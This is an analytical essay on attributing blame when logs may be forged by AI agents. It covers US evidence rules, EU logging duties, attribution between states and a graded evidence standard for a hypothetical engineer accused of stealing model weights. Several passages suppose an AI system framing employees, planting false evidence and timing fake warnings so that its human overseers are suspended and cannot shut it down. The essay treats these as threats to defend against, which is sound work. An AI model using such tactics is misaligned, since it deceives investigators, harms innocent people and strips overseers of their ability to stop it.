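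Rule 707 would help the engineer if prosecutors offered an AI tool's analysis of the logs. It probably wouldn't cover the logs themselves, because a record that an account opened a session is not an expert's opinion. The committee is also unlikely to tighten the existing rule for ordinary logs soon. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* cites an October 2025 committee memo warning that abolishing that rule could have unintended consequences for "simple machine-generated evidence".

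Rule 707 has stalled. The committee decided in May 2026 not to send it forward, and the committee above it agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes experts at a 15 October meeting struggling to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

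The committee also has a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. Anyone who called an item fake would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee sees no need for the rule yet, partly because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had reported a deepfake challenge.

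That survey could count only the fakes that somebody questioned. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a Texas case in which federal prosecutors charged a person based on audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated, though nobody has established that the informant used AI. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction.

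The draft fits the engineer's case badly because it concerns items that generative AI has fabricated, whereas an entry made with her stolen token is genuine. If somebody did alter the log, she would need evidence of the alteration before the company had to prove anything, and the company holds the records that might contain that evidence.

### The EU's logging duty and the law on dismissal

The EU's AI Act covers an earlier stage, when systems create their records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The Act also requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built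 into regulated products.

Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, anchors or outside log keepers, so a company could comply with a log that its own administrators can rewrite. The Act could also require logs from the tool that flagged the engineer but not from the agent that may have framed her. A tool that monitors employees' behaviour may well be high-risk, but a coding agent isn't high-risk just because it has access to a model's weights.

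None of these rules applies to dismissal from a job. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss an employee without proving anything. A British tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. An employer could pass that test with logs that later turn out to be false.

### Accusations between states

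In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. After an incident, states should consider all relevant information, including how hard it is to identify who was responsible. The experts added that showing an attack came from a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame its government, and that states should substantiate their accusations. The engineer likewise needs to distinguish an account from the person who used it.

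The norms don't state how much evidence is enough or who should check it. The United States and Britain have both said that international law doesn't require them to publish the evidence behind an accusation.

Microsoft proposed in 2016 that experts from governments, companies and universities should examine major attacks together. *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 report from the American research organisation RAND, instead proposed a consortium without any government members. States have set up neither. Either body could compare records from several countries, which a level 3 adversary inside one organisation couldn't rewrite. But it would depend on victims for its data and probably on a few security companies for analysis, so a level 4 adversary might mislead it along with everyone else.

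RAND has also tested how people act when they don't know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it.

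The players' plans depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If an AI system had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so an AI system that planted evidence against China could turn the United States against a country whose help it needed.

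Players in the exercise wanted faster attribution, and fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses. However, the exercise never gave them a confident but false attribution. A week later in game time, they received confirmation that AI agents were responsible. When an adversary is steering the evidence, faster attribution may only lead people to blame the wrong party sooner.

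The players also listed "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Agreeing on such steps beforehand helps. In similar exercises in Europe, players without clear thresholds spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

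### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures that began on 12 November 2026 disrupted Microsoft's email, halted flights across the US, and affected JPMorgan's online banking and the National Security Agency's internal network. US officials had to make public statements about blame within days. On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the failures were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026) report in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*. He attributed them to separate maintenance work and technical changes, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

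Two days earlier the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had claimed "98% certainty" that there was no cyberattack. In a television interview covered by Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), he gave as his reasons that nobody had claimed responsibility and that intelligence officials saw no suspicious traffic or "footprints". He also suggested that AI had caused the failures, citing an unnamed person in the technology industry.

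The denial may well be right. None of the affected companies had blamed an attacker, and ordinary faults seem to explain several of the failures. But a lack of traces is weak evidence against an adversary that can erase them. To rule out a common cause, somebody would have to compare records from all the organisations, as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared theirs in July. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), considered a common agent very unlikely but added that "we can't rule out that possibility."

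Published accounts differ on what grounded the flights. Hindustan Times attributes the problem to an old router, while The Vanguard USA attributes it to newly installed ones. Senator Jack Reed called for an independent investigation, according to AND Magazine's *AI keeps crossing lines*. Senator Chuck Schumer wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December.

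Mullin had much less evidence for his claim about AI than for his denial of an attack. If the engineer's employer accepted "the AI did it" on one unnamed person's opinion, any thief could use the same excuse.

### A graded rule

Different decisions need different amounts of evidence because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose that suspending an innocent engineer for three days does one unit of harm, and leaving a thief's account open does 20. If p is the probability of guilt, suspension is worthwhile when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5%). Suppose also that dismissing an innocent engineer is ten times as bad as keeping a guilty one whose access the company has already cut off. Dismissal is then worthwhile only when p is above 10/11 (about 91%).

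A threshold isn't enough by itself, because p depends heavily on guesses, such as the chance that an adversary held the administrator's credential. The company therefore also needs a rule about where its evidence comes from:

| Step | Minimum evidence | Who decides | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment measure, such as suspending an account | One credible warning, even a single log entry | The security officer on duty | After 72 hours, or 14 days if somebody outside the security team renews it |
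| Dismissal | Two items that no level 3 adversary could have falsified together, at least one of which links the act to the person and not just the account | A panel of three, two of them from outside the company | It doesn't, but the panel must reopen the case if either item proves unreliable |
| Prosecution | Two items that no level 4 adversary could have falsified together, including one that no software produced | A public prosecutor, then a court | When either item proves unreliable, unless the prosecutor can replace it by a date the court sets |
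| Retaliation by a state | The evidence for a prosecution, plus records from a second country that officials have confirmed in person, and a report from a team assigned to argue for other culprits | The head of government, after informing the legislature | After 30 days, unless the government presents its evidence again |

These rules set minimums, so a criminal court would still need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The panel needs outsiders because the company may be liable for its agents and so is not a neutral judge.

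### Acting while an attack continues

A company under attack can't wait for a panel, and under this rule it doesn't have to. Security staff can revoke the engineer's tokens and disconnect the file server on a single warning, because neither step depends on who is guilty. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before it knew whose agents were responsible. Dismissing the engineer as well would add little protection if she is the thief, since she has already lost her access, and it wouldn't stop the attack if she isn't.

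The suspension should also cover every AI agent that could have acted through her account. Otherwise, an AI system that framed her would get rid of her and carry on working. Suspending her and the agents disrupts the company more, but makes framing her much less useful to the AI system.

Some emergency steps have effects that are hard to reverse. RAND's players worried about the side effects of shutting down infrastructure. Restoring a hospital's electricity, for example, won't undo the harm done while it was off. Officials should need stronger evidence of danger before taking such steps, though they may not need to know who caused the danger.

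### Suspending the people who could stop it

An adversarial AI system could use containment measures to remove its overseers. Suppose six people are authorized to shut down the company's AI system, and each suspension lasts 14 days. If the AI system plants one warning every two days, all six will be suspended by the tenth day, before the first one returns. If suspensions last only 72 hours, it can plant a warning every 12 hours and remove all six in two and a half days. Each suspension might look reasonable to the officer who orders it.

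The company should therefore treat the power to stop the system differently from the power to copy its weights. A suspended overseer would lose access to the weights but could still order a shutdown if one colleague agreed. A thief would gain little from being able to order a shutdown, and requiring a colleague's agreement would make it harder for a saboteur to misuse that power. If a second overseer comes under suspicion within a month, someone outside the company should review both cases and consider suspending the AI system instead.

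Renewals also need a limit, because a manager who wants to get rid of the engineer could otherwise end one suspension and begin another the next morning. The company could require new evidence for each renewal, count all suspensions towards one yearly limit, and pay her while she is suspended. Once she reaches the limit, the company must either meet the standard for dismissal or let her return.

### Raw records and an expert

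The engineer can answer the accusation only if the evidence survives. When the company suspends her account, it should seal her laptop, copy the file server's disk and preserve the records of every agent that could have used the account. Within a few days, her expert should receive complete copies and get the log's roots directly from the outside parties that hold them. She should choose the expert and the company should pay, since few employees could afford one.

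The company may reply that its logs contain trade secrets. The expert could sign a confidentiality agreement and examine the records in a locked room at the company, using the expert's own equipment. If the company still refuses access, the panel should ignore those records. Similarly, under American law, a judge can dismiss the charges if the government won't disclose classified information that a defendant needs.

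### "The AI did it"

Courts already deal with defendants who call genuine evidence fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that Canadian judges should not accept such a claim just because deepfake technology exists, but should not dismiss it without considering it either. In 2025 an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

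A company could follow the same approach if it gave the engineer the records before she had to prove anything. She would then have to point to something specific, such as an agent that held her token at 02:16 or a session that began on a machine she never used. Having an agent on her laptop wouldn't be enough, because many colleagues would have one too. The company would have to answer with evidence that the agent couldn't have produced. If it had kept no records of its agents' actions, the doubt should count in her favour, which would give companies a reason to keep such records.

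She may be innocent and still find nothing, because a careful level 2 adversary could have deleted the traces. The company should not treat her failure to find anything as evidence of guilt, and it would still need two independent pieces of evidence to dismiss her.

Some guilty people will keep their jobs under this rule. A thief who left traces only in her employer's systems could blame an agent, and investigators might never find corroborating evidence. The company can limit the damage by requiring two people to approve every transfer of model weights. It can also discipline her for any policy violation it can prove, such as giving an agent her password.

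### A manufactured second source

An adversary that knows the rule will try to supply both items, as the forger in Turkey's Sledgehammer case may have done. If an AI system ordered a portable drive in the engineer's name and faked a message from her to a colleague, the company would have a log, a drive and the colleague as a witness.

Investigators can make corroboration harder to fake by choosing at random where to look. Suppose an employee is accused of selling a model's weights, and a real sale would normally leave traces in ten places outside the company, such as her bank, her phone company and the records of the outside server's owner. An adversary has planted false traces in three of them. If investigators pick three places at random, the chance that they pick exactly those three is 1 in 120. An employer can't demand her bank records, but she could offer them, and police could ask a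 court for them.

The method works less well against a guilty person who covered her tracks, because the evidence against her would also appear in only some of the ten places. Finding nothing in one place therefore doesn't clear her. But if investigators find supporting evidence only where an AI system could have put it, they should not count it as a second source.

### Applying the rule to the engineer

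The company discovers the transfer in April, and its logs name the engineer. A security officer suspends her account and the agents that could use it, and seals her laptop. Three days later, a manager from another department renews the suspension because an outside witness's signature shows that nobody has changed the transfer entry since 3 March.

The panel then counts the evidence for dismissal. Someone with one credential could have changed all three logs before they were anchored, so the logs count as one item. The colleague who remembers her asking about large files is a separate source if they spoke in person, but her question shows only an interest in moving files, not that she made this copy. The evidence therefore doesn't meet the minimum for dismissal, even though the company's estimate of 98.5% is well above the 91% threshold. That estimate depends on managers' guesses about the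 stolen credential and the colleague's story, which is a reason to keep the rule even in a case like this one, where they will be tempted to abandon it.

The answer would change if the outside server's owner produced a rental contract and one of the owner's employees remembered the engineer signing it in person. The contract and the employee's memory would link her to where the weights were sent, and her employer's administrators could not have falsified either. The panel could then dismiss her, and a prosecutor would have evidence that no software produced.

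If the server turned out to be in another country, its location would not be enough to blame that country's government. If no further evidence appeared within 14 days, the suspension would lapse and the engineer would return to work. Her laptop would stay sealed in case investigators needed to examine it again.
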